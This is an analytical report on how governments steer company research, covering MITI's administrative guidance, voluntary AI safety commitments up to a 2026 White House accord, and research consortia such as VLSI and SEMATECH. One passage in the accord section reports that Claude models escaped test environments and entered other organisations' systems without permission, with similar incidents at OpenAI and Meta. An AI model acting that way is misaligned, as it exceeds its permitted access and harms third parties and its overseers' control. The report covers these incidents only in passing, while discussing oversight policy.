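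The main statistical challenge is *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993), which compared the cheap loans, tax relief, subsidies and trade protection that the government gave different sectors. A disproportionate amount went to slow-growing sectors, and the paper found no evidence that the support raised productivity. *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade* (Pinkovskiy, 2008) repeated most of the analysis for the 1990s and found no robust link between support and growth. Both results are consistent with a government that was helping politically influential industries rather than choosing those most likely to succeed.

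As with research subsidies, the link between support and slow growth doesn't show that one caused the other. The finding is also more about whether the policy was wise than whether it could influence companies. According to Pinkovskiy's summary, Beason and Weinstein found that labour and capital did flow towards the favoured industries. This suggests that MITI and other ministries could move resources even when they chose badly. But the study measured money and trade protection, not informal requests, and it covered whole sectors rather than research projects.

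Historians have found many cases in which the results were far from what MITI had planned. Shimamoto describes a state-backed company that MITI set up in 1959 to build the YS-11 passenger plane. Six manufacturers agreed to make the parts. The company paid their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to cut costs or find out what airlines wanted. By March 1970 the company's losses exceeded its capital by 8.6 billion yen, and it lost another 14.5 billion the following year. The manufacturers argued that the government should pay because they had only followed instructions. Shimamoto considers computers the one success among his three cases, and attributes it to MITI's failure to get its first plan accepted. The computer makers shared some development and sales costs but still had to compete with one another.

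The sceptics are more convincing when they deny that MITI directed the Japanese economy than when they say it had no effect on companies. The mills cut production under threat, and the computer makers paired up within months of a request, though a subsidy depended on their doing so. There is much less evidence that guidance alone ever persuaded a company to pay for research it did not want to do.

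### How the law limited guidance

In the 1960s, courts began to restrict the use of one power to enforce another policy. MITI had refused to let a trade group ship industrial equipment to fairs in China because the export would have broken an informal agreement among American allies. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal because the export law allowed the ministry to consider only direct economic effects, which did not include the risk of American retaliation.

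In the next major case, prosecutors charged Japanese oil refiners that had worked closely with MITI to limit production and fix prices when Arab producers cut oil supplies in the early 1970s. The Tokyo High Court convicted the companies in 1980, and in 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the verdicts against all but two companies and one executive. The refiners had started the cartel themselves, and MITI's involvement did not excuse them. The Supreme Court accepted that officials could still give guidance on prices where circumstances required it, if they used reasonable means and did not defeat the basic purpose of competition law. But after the judgment, a company could no longer assume that a ministry's approval would protect it from prosecution.

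Parliament then set limits on guidance in a general law, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993, English version by Japanese Law Translation). The Act defines guidance as recommendations, advice or similar acts by which officials seek certain conduct from specified persons without exercising formal authority. Officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and may not treat anyone worse for refusing. They may not pressure a company by hinting at a licensing power that they cannot or do not intend to use. They must explain the purpose of a request and who is responsible for it, and must usually put it in writing if the company asks. When they make requests to several companies for the same purpose, they must generally publish guidelines.

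The Act therefore allows the request but prohibits the retaliation that used to make it effective. A company may still struggle to prove that an official delayed a permit because the company had refused a request. Japan still uses guidance in new fields, including in its 2025 AI law.

By 1993 MITI had lost many of the powers that once backed its requests. The share of imports by volume that were free of restrictions rose from 44% in 1960 to 92% in 1963. The government freed most technology imports in 1968, and a new exchange law in 1980 made foreign transactions free in principle. Large companies also came to rely less on bank loans. MITI turned increasingly to visions, tax relief and subsidised projects, such as the VLSI project on chips and the Fifth Generation project on computers. It could still get companies to attend its meetings and join its projects, but it now had to rely more on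 offering benefits than on threatening to withdraw them.

### When guidance moved companies

The Japanese cases suggest five conditions under which guidance is likely to change what companies do. These conditions come from a handful of famous disputes, so they are hypotheses to test elsewhere. A company that needed nothing from the government and still made a costly change at its request would be evidence against the first two.

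1. **The official body controls something the company needs and cannot quickly replace.** An investigator can check how long the company could operate without it. The cotton mills needed imported cotton, whereas Sumitomo had a large enough reserve of coal to hold out for many months.

2. **Officials can credibly withhold it over an unrelated matter.** Past refusals of permits and court rulings are the best evidence. MITI's threats lost credibility as imports became free and judges ruled against it.

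3. **Most of the industry wants the result, or loses little by complying.** Minutes and press reports may show who first proposed the measure, and company accounts may show what it cost. The other steelmakers wanted production limits, and the computer makers received money for forming groups.

4. **The request leaves companies in control of their own business.** This can be judged from what they would have to give up. The computer makers rejected a single national company but accepted shared development.

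5. **Officials can tell whether each company has complied.** The test is whether they have figures for individual companies that they can verify. MITI could count bales of yarn or tons of steel, but it could not check a change in research so easily.

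## Voluntary commitments by AI labs

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, usually drafted with a government and not enforced by law. It is the closest equivalent in AI to the administrative guidance MITI gave Japanese companies. Unlike many of MITI's requests, these promises are public, so a company gets good publicity for signing even if it changes nothing. Whether a promise changes any research depends on much the same conditions as in Japan, especially what the government can withhold and whether it can check the result.

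### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another eight companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Most commitments concerned how companies would test, protect and describe their models. Their promises included having outside experts look for dangerous abilities, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and labeling AI-generated audio and images.

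Under the heading "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", the companies committed "generally" to advancing AI safety research, along with empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. The commitment included no deadline and no amount of money, staff or compute. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, made the same month, did include an amount.

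The administration was preparing an executive order on AI, though it had no import quota to withhold. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time that the promises were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than those already available. The companies said they would keep to them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. They may therefore have signed partly to persuade officials that a strict law was unnecessary.

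*ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI*, an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, predicted that the White House and the companies could easily declare success without the companies doing much new. For research, that would mean relabelling existing work instead of doing more.

### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence that each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero means that the team found insufficient public evidence. The company may still have acted, since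 only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they did.

Half of the companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures only because their models produced neither, which slightly inflates the average. Leaving out those four items lowers it to about 47%.

On the research commitment the companies averaged 55%, but its four items produced very different results:

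| Item in the research commitment | Companies that met it, out of 16 | Example of what earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Google's team reviews products before launch |
| Advance AI safety research | 12 | Scale AI produced a test for dangerous knowledge about weapons |
| Advance privacy | 10 | IBM released free privacy tools for developers |
| Protect children | 11 | Meta worked with child-protection groups |

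The point for safety research was easy to earn. Scale AI got it for one benchmark, and Google, which regularly publishes and funds safety research, got the same point. Cohere got it for a programme that supports outside researchers and for letting people test its system by attacking it. Adobe did not get it because Wang and colleagues did not count its work on fairness as safety research. They said they had to set their own minimum standard because the White House had never specified one.

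OpenAI also received the point, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024. The company was still publishing safety research, so the score is correct by the study's rules. But the score does not measure how much research a company does or whether the amount is rising.

The item on trust and safety teams came closer to measuring effort. To meet it, a company had to show that its team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection qualified because of the authority they gave their teams. No company earned the point by disclosing a budget or headcount.

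It is also unclear how much of the work the companies did because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues used a language model to help find evidence and asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so work from the six months before anyone signed could count. They had no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the commitments mostly described existing practice at these companies.

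Companies complied most readily where it helped them commercially. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and no company met the item on helping citizens understand AI. Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets credit, though a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security.

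Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories what they had done in the year since signing. Six replied, and she found evidence that they had invested in safety research. But these were the companies' own accounts, and a company that was already investing before it signed could have given the same answer.

### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

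A narrower request had more visible results. Before Britain's AI summit in November 2023, six leading companies published, at the British government's request, descriptions of how they assessed and reduced risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including several from outside the United States, such as Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more joined later.

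The main promise at Seoul was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for, what level of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches that level. Anyone can check whether a company has published one. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, and the other nine followed after it.

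No government could fine a company for missing the deadline. The pressure came mainly from the prospect of arriving in Paris without a framework when competitors had one. Some of the nine might have written one anyway, since their largest rivals already had. But all nine did so within about a year of making a specific promise with a deadline, which is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores.

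Research was again a minor part of the promise. The signatories said they would keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risks, and they repeated the 2023 language about prioritising research on societal risks, but gave no amount for either. A framework can still lead to some research, because a company that promises to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon needs a test, and somebody has to develop it. But the company can also use a test that another organisation has built, or write a framework so general that it needs no new tests.

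### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document at the White House. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that labs use. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply his preferred name for AI in general. The fullest account of the terms is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

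1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
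4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to the text, it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

None of these terms commits a company to do safety research, so the accord is weaker in this respect than the 2023 commitments, which at least mentioned it. The accord is more specific about oversight, because whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee is a yes-or-no question. It could still lead to research indirectly. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a very capable model is aligned, so a company that took the first layer seriously would have to improve its methods. But a company could also run its existing tests and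 report that its controls are in place.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, and Duball considers this notable in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it is the agency most likely to pursue a broken public promise. Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (The Straits Times, 2026), but he did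 not say who would sit on it.

Much of the pressure came from events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Midterm elections were also five weeks away.

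The government's own threat was weaker. Trump opposed new federal legislation, so the companies had little reason to fear a law if they refused to sign. The administration could hurt a lab in other ways, as the Pentagon had when it sanctioned Anthropic in a separate dispute. It could also help the companies, which badly wanted data centres built quickly. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for this despite local opposition. Like the Japanese steelmakers who asked MITI to endorse their own limits, most of the companies gained from the arrangement and gave up little. Amodei, who wanted slower development of frontier models, called the accord only "a start".

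The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), the order tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law, but changing the term gives labs no reason to change their research.

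Other dealings between the administration and the labs are harder to judge because they are not public. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish its rulebook and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Without a publication rule like Japan's, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has privately asked for safety research.

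### Japan's AI law

Japan's parliament passed an act on the development and use of AI in May 2025, and it took full effect in September. Under the act, companies are to cooperate with the government's AI policies. Officials can also investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance and advice, but there are no fines for ignoring them. The act mainly aims to promote AI in Japan and does not require anyone to spend a given amount on safety research.

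An early dispute showed how hard it is to measure the effect of such guidance. In October 2025 the Japanese government asked OpenAI not to infringe the rights of anime and game creators with Sora 2, its new video generator. OpenAI changed its policy, but it had announced plans to give rights holders more control about a week before the minister responsible spoke publicly about the request. Complaints from rights holders and the risk of lawsuits in several countries probably mattered more.

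Japan's government also has less to withhold than MITI did in 1952. The largest labs are American and do not need Japanese permission to buy chips or license technology. The 1993 ban on retaliation still applies. Officials can embarrass a company, use existing laws on copyright or privacy, or choose another supplier for government work. These measures might get a product changed, but they are unlikely to alter how a lab in California divides its research budget.

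### Commitments by Chinese companies

The Chinese government can withhold far more from AI companies than the US government can. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed AI safety commitments. They promised to create safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and advance frontier safety research. As in Washington, the companies did not specify how much they would spend on this research.

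The Chinese companies signed these commitments through an industry alliance with close links to a research institute under China's industry ministry. Since 2023 they have had to register public chatbots with the country's internet regulator before releasing them. A lab that annoyed the authorities could therefore lose access to its market, much as a Japanese spinning mill could have lost its imported cotton. There is no public evidence that officials threatened anyone over the commitments, but the risk of losing market access may have made threats unnecessary.

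Stronger government pressure does not necessarily lead to more safety research. A company under pressure has a strong reason to sign, so signing reveals little about its intentions. Officials may also care more about political content and social stability than about the risks that safety researchers study, and companies would probably focus on what officials check. No one has published scores like Wang and colleagues' for the Chinese commitments. METR counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in 2025, none of them Chinese, although Zhipu had promised one at the Seoul summit.

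### Whether commitments change research

Commitments clearly change what companies publish. The frameworks that followed Seoul are the best example, and the accord should produce some board committees and auditors' reports. There is much less evidence on whether commitments change research effort, because nobody outside the labs has a consistent record of the money, staff or compute that went into safety before and after a company signed. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute has no comparable figure from early 2023, so it is unclear whether the share rose or fell after the company made its promises.

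A lab can also report growing safety research while giving it less priority. If its research budget quadruples and safety's share falls from 10% to 5%, it spends twice as much on safety as before. The lab would appear to have kept a promise to "advance" safety research, even though it had shifted its priorities toward other research.

Even if safety's share of the labs' research rose, that would not prove that the commitments worked. The first White House commitments came eight months after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people had started to use these models and complain about their faults. The labs' published research did move towards alignment and testing in these years, but customers' demand for more reliable models could also explain the change. A useful study would compare companies that signed with similar ones that did not, starting well before the commitments. This is hard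 now that nearly every leading American lab has signed a commitment of some kind.

A commitment might still affect a lab in ways outsiders cannot see. Safety researchers have to compete for compute inside their own company, and they can cite a commitment signed by the chief executive in budget meetings. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that this may not help much.

As a cheap improvement, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish, six months after making a commitment, what it has done to meet each part and whether that differs from what it would have done anyway. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate the difference, so someone would need to see their records. The auditors that the accord calls for will already be inside the companies and could check research budgets too, but their job under the accord is to assess the controls.

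### Steps towards law or substitutes for it

Supporters of voluntary commitments often see them as a first stage. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the 2023 commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that they would lead to binding rules. Three months later they partly did. The Center reported that an executive order required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when training them and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments were never withdrawn.

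The safety frameworks have had a more lasting effect on the law. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish one and allows fines for violations. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the plan would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. A lab has good reason to support a law that matches what it already does, because the cost of complying then falls mostly on competitors that do less. Such laws are therefore easier to pass, but less likely to change the behaviour of the labs that helped to shape them.

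Critics think the promises take the place of law. Basu writes that Washington responded to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far with self-regulation, in the form of the 2026 accord. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the signing as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. But Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would reduce the risks. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

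It is hard to show that the accord prevented a law. Congress was already at an impasse and the president already opposed legislation, so a federal law probably would not have passed that autumn even without the accord. Duball calls the accord a stopgap, which fits the facts better than calling it a first step or a substitute for legislation. Its text leaves room for later legislation but sets no date or condition for it.

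The two views are also easier to reconcile when commitments on research are considered separately from the others. Promises to test models and publish safety plans have become legal duties at least twice, because legislators can copy them into a statute and officials can check whether companies comply. The promise to prioritise safety research, made in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, was never specific enough for that. No American law has made it a duty, and by September 2026 the White House had stopped asking for it.

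## Research consortia that served their members' aims

A company that joins a research consortium has to contribute money, staff or both to work it shares with other firms, often its rivals, whereas it can sign a voluntary commitment without spending anything. Governments have promoted many consortia, and economists have measured their effects more thoroughly than the effects of requests or promises.

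### What a research consortium is

Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, define a consortium as an agreement between several firms to share the costs and benefits of future research. The members may work in a common laboratory or in their own, and a government may pay some of the costs or none.

A government gives a subsidy to a company, which need not work with anyone else. A joint venture usually has fewer members and a narrower purpose than a research consortium, and many make and sell a product. In a standards body, companies agree on specifications such as the size of a connector, but each does its own research.

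Japan gave research consortia a legal form in 1961. Members could write off three quarters of the cost of experimental equipment in three years, and companies had formed 107 of these consortia by May 1988 (Hane, 1990, *Government-Promoted Collective Research and Development in Japan*). The government was phasing out research subsidies to individual companies at the time, according to Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*. A company that wanted a large subsidy had to join a consortium, so joining did not prove that it wanted to work with its rivals.

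### Why rivals join and why they hold back

The most obvious reason to join a consortium is to share costs. Chipmakers produce chips on round slices of silicon called wafers. A larger wafer holds more chips but requires new machines throughout the factory. Intel led one change of wafer size and IBM led the next. Each bought test wafers, helped suppliers pay for new machines and guaranteed to buy the results. Both companies told Ham and colleagues that this had cost them more than they gained from being first. Developing machines for the next change, to wafers 300 millimetres across, was likely to cost more than $10 billion, and no company was willing to lead alone.

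Sharing also spreads the risk of failure and can give everyone compatible tools. After IBM's change, chipmakers had to cope with ten systems for carrying wafers around a factory. For 300-millimetre wafers, they agreed in advance to accept only two.

Some companies join consortia mainly to learn. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, so a consortium was one of the few ways to find out what other firms knew. Sakakibara distinguishes this motive from cost-sharing because sharing costs can let a company spend less for the same result, while learning may require it to spend more. To learn, a company needs its own researchers who can understand and use what the others know. In Japan, members did spend more on research when a consortium brought together firms with different kinds of knowledge.

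Companies hold back mainly because they may lose their lead if they share their best methods. Even a successful project may bring them little profit if it lowers every member's costs at once, because competition then forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Companies also prefer to keep their best researchers for their own projects. Executives at Cypress Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more to work at a consortium.

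### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976, as Japan opened its computer market, MITI brought five of the country's computer makers into a project on the very large-scale integration (VLSI) chips that future computers would need. A VLSI chip holds a very large number of transistors. The five companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. An account by METI, MITI's successor, lists seven members because it includes two companies that the five owned jointly. Oki, which had belonged to one of MITI's three computer groups, was not a member.

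Ham and colleagues describe the companies' collaboration in the 1970s as coerced, and the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations* reports that opinions differed on whether rivals should have a joint laboratory. The compromise was to divide the work. Researchers from the companies used the joint laboratory to study subjects on which their employers did not compete, mainly how to draw extremely fine patterns on silicon with electron beams, which every member would need to do whatever chips it planned to sell. The companies developed the chips in their own laboratories, where most of the research took place.

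Even with this division, the members found it hard to trust one another. The project also had trouble attracting their best researchers. Observers said this was because its goal of catching up with IBM was close to the companies' commercial plans.

Accounts of the project's size differ widely:

| Account | Period | Total cost | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METI | 1976–79 | 73 billion yen | 29 billion yen (40%) |
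| Sakakibara | 1975–85 | 130 billion yen | 22%, or about 29 billion yen |
| Ham and colleagues | 1976–86 | about $560 million | 40% until 1979, then none |
| National Academies | 1976–80 | not given | 60%, repayable from profits |

The first three accounts are consistent once we allow for the different periods they cover. The government paid about 29 billion yen in the early years and then stopped, while the companies kept spending their own money until the mid-1980s, so accounts covering a longer period give a larger total and a smaller public share. The National Academies' figure of 60% does not fit. It may be the companies' share, given by mistake, since they paid 44 billion of the first 73 billion yen.

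METI credits the project with the most advanced technology of its time for making fine patterns on chips. It also reports that products using the results had sales of more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983, about 30 times what the project had cost by 1979. But that figure is for sales rather than profits, and the companies would have sold many chips without the project.

Japan's share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. *Japan's New Approach to Collaborative International R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts its 1988 share for integrated circuits alone at 50.3%. It is unknown how much of this rise came from the VLSI project. NTT, the state-owned telephone company, ran chip projects at the same time, and Ham and colleagues consider the project's direct effects on competitiveness far from clear. METI estimated that government subsidies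 were no more than 0.5% of the five companies' sales.

The project probably changed the speed of research more than its direction. All five companies needed better chips to compete with IBM and would have worked on them anyway. After the public money ended, they spent about 57 billion yen more on the project, which suggests the subject suited them. MITI had more influence on how they did the research. Without its pressure, the five would probably not have set up a joint laboratory, and they might have put less effort into methods their rivals could also use.

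### Patents from Japanese consortia

The VLSI project is the most famous of 237 consortia that Sakakibara identified as having the Japanese government's backing between 1959 and 1992. She and Lee Branstetter studied many of the others in *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) and found that companies that joined more consortia spent more on research and got more out of it. For each additional consortium a company joined in a year, it obtained between 4% and 8% more patents per dollar of research.

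As with research subsidies, this could partly reflect selection, because companies with strong research are more likely to join and governments tend to pick promising subjects. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to allow for this using data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes closest to each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then compared each member's patent counts in those classes before, during and after the project with those of similar companies that had not joined.

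Patenting in the chosen fields rose for both members and non-members, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect. Members' patenting rose more, and the extra gain was about 5% in the comparison that best accounted for each company's existing strengths. This estimate used American patents, which Japanese companies usually sought only for their more promising ideas.

The timing of the gain suggests that members were also protecting their own interests. Their lead over non-members shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. In many consortia, patents from the joint research belonged to the consortium rather than to the company whose staff made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back useful ideas until the consortium ended and they could patent them alone.

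Consortia did best when managers described the work as basic research and when the members already worked on similar technology. Consortia of companies that competed in the same product markets tended to do worse, but this finding is weaker and was not statistically significant in the strictest test. The most promising members would therefore be companies with related technology and different customers, such as a camera maker and a maker of chip equipment that both work on lenses.

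A consortium's budget had little connection with its results, and Branstetter and Sakakibara concluded that design mattered more than money. But they had to assume that members shared each budget equally, and such rough figures could hide a real effect of spending.

It is hard to tell from these results whether companies changed direction. A company could obtain 5% more patents in a field because it moved researchers there or because the same researchers became more productive, and the data do not show how each company divided its research between fields. In interviews, companies said they often paid for a parallel project of their own when they thought a consortium's technology would sell.

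Managers thought the benefits of consortia were modest. In 398 responses to a survey by Sakakibara, they mentioned researcher training and greater awareness of research more often than products, and they did not consider consortia critical to their competitive position.

### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmakers could threaten national security. Over the next year, fourteen of those chipmakers formed SEMATECH (Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology). A 1984 law had already relaxed competition rules for joint research. The Department of Defense agreed to pay half of the consortium's budget of about $200 million a year. From 1987 to 1996 the government and the members each contributed about $850 million.

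Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Members also lent the laboratory in Austin, Texas, 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six months and two and a half years each. Only American-owned companies could join.

SEMATECH originally planned for its members to develop better production methods together. The members were reluctant, because a company's production methods largely determine how cheaply it can make its chips. In its second year, SEMATECH began to turn to projects with the suppliers of chipmaking machines. Every member bought such machines and could benefit from better ones without revealing its own methods. Spending on these projects rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. The suppliers had secrets too, so most of the work moved from Austin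 to their plants.

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had stopped developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead.

SEMATECH is a better example of a change in direction than the VLSI project. A chipmaker that pays to improve a supplier's machine also helps its rivals, and a consortium can solve this problem by making all its members contribute. But some of the money probably replaced what members were already giving to suppliers. SEMATECH also shifted to working with suppliers because its members were unwilling to share secrets, not because the government had decided which research the country needed.

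There is little evidence on whether the suppliers then did more research themselves. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang compared suppliers that cooperated with SEMATECH to those that did not. Most of their estimates suggested a small increase in research spending as a share of sales, but they were too uncertain to rule out no effect or a fall.

The government had planned to fund SEMATECH for five years but did so for nine. By the mid-1990s the semiconductor industry had recovered and Congress had become more sceptical of such programmes. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up federal money, which ended in 1996. Its annual budget fell only from about $180 million to $160 million because private contributions rose from about $90 million to $160 million, though some of this came from new foreign partners. Flamm and Wang say the only certain conclusion is that many members found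 SEMATECH worth paying for.

The recovery of American chipmakers is weaker evidence of success. The dollar had fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition. The market had also shifted from memory chips to microprocessors, where American companies were strong.

### What happened to members' research spending

The most influential study of SEMATECH, *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), examined whether membership raised or lowered companies' research spending. It used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. It compared research spending as a share of sales, controlling for each company's age and past spending and for industry-wide changes.

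Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales from what it would otherwise have been. For the members in the sample, this came to about $300 million in 1991. The reduction was equal to about 12% of the research these companies would otherwise have done, or 9% of research by all the companies in the sample. These figures include members' payments to SEMATECH, so it must have reduced spending in their own laboratories by more.

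Irwin and Klenow read the fall in members' research spending as a sign that they were duplicating less work. If 14 companies each spend $10 million testing the same machine, sharing one test would cut their total spending from $140 million to $10 million and give them the same information. If SEMATECH had mainly persuaded companies to pay for research that benefited the whole industry, their spending should have risen. Since it fell, Irwin and Klenow saw little support for the usual argument for a subsidy. Companies that save money by sharing research have reason to do so without a subsidy.

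The less favourable reading is that public money crowded out private spending. With $100 million of public money a year and a $300 million fall in private spending, the leverage ratio would be –3. But the ratio measures spending, not knowledge, so it would be just as negative if the companies had only stopped repeating one another's work.

The government paid only about $100 million a year, so public money cannot have replaced all of the $300 million that members are estimated to have cut from their research spending. If the estimate is right, most of the cut must have been duplicate work or research that nobody did any more. Productivity figures might have shown which, but they varied too much from year to year. Members' profits rose by 5% to 7% of sales relative to other companies. This is several times the estimated saving on research, so the rise probably had other causes as well.

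Irwin and Klenow asked SEMATECH's 14 members how it had affected their research spending, but only five replied. Two said that SEMATECH had allowed them to spend less on research. The other three said that it had not changed their total, so their contributions redirected part of their existing research budgets.

Flamm and Wang later found serious problems with the estimate. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results in their main table, and one apparent fall of about one percentage point was really close to zero. Some companies in the sample did not make semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the estimates still varied widely with the method and the choice of companies. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the amount.

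They also argued that a fall would not settle whether the subsidy was justified. Even when a company keeps an invention to itself, society may gain more from it than the company does. Sharing can also lead to new research. If two companies split the cost of a project's early stages, each may find it worthwhile to go on to later stages that neither could have afforded alone.

When a government wants more research on a subject, the companies in a consortium may use it to save money instead. This seems most likely when members have similar skills and already pay for the same work, as the chipmakers did. In Japan, the increase in spending came from consortia whose members had more to learn from one another.

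### Consortia without public money

The change to 300-millimetre wafers led to two new consortia with no direct government funding. The International 300mm Initiative, or I300I, began in 1995 as part of SEMATECH and had 13 members from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. Ten Japanese companies formed Selete (Semiconductor Leading Edge Technologies) early the next year. The two groups' members made most of the world's chips.

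I300I and Selete both tested machines from suppliers around the world. Selete also had its own laboratory, helped develop the machines and spent about $56 million a year. I300I spent about $24 million, after its members had rejected an early plan for up to $100 million. It left development to the suppliers, who therefore carried most of the risk.

These consortia show that rivals will pay for joint research without a subsidy when they share an expensive problem. Earlier public money still helped, at least in the American case. I300I rented space in SEMATECH's laboratory, copied its system of borrowing staff from members, and used its method for calculating the lifetime cost of a machine.

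Joint planning can also lead a whole industry into the same mistake. Chipmakers had expected to have seven trial production lines for the new wafers in 1998, but none was running by that summer. Demand for chips had fallen, and engineers had found ways to get more out of the old wafers. Suppliers that had kept to the chipmakers' schedule were worse off than those that had ignored it, because they had spent $25 million or more on each machine and had little prospect of significant sales before 2002.

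Before setting up Selete, the Japanese companies had asked the government to help pay for the wafer tests and for research on more advanced production methods. MITI agreed to fund only the advanced research, which was further from the market. It did so through a separate consortium, ASET (Association of Super-advanced Electronics Technologies), which received $100 million in its first year. The companies paid for the machines they expected to need soon.

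## Research programmes that served the government's aims

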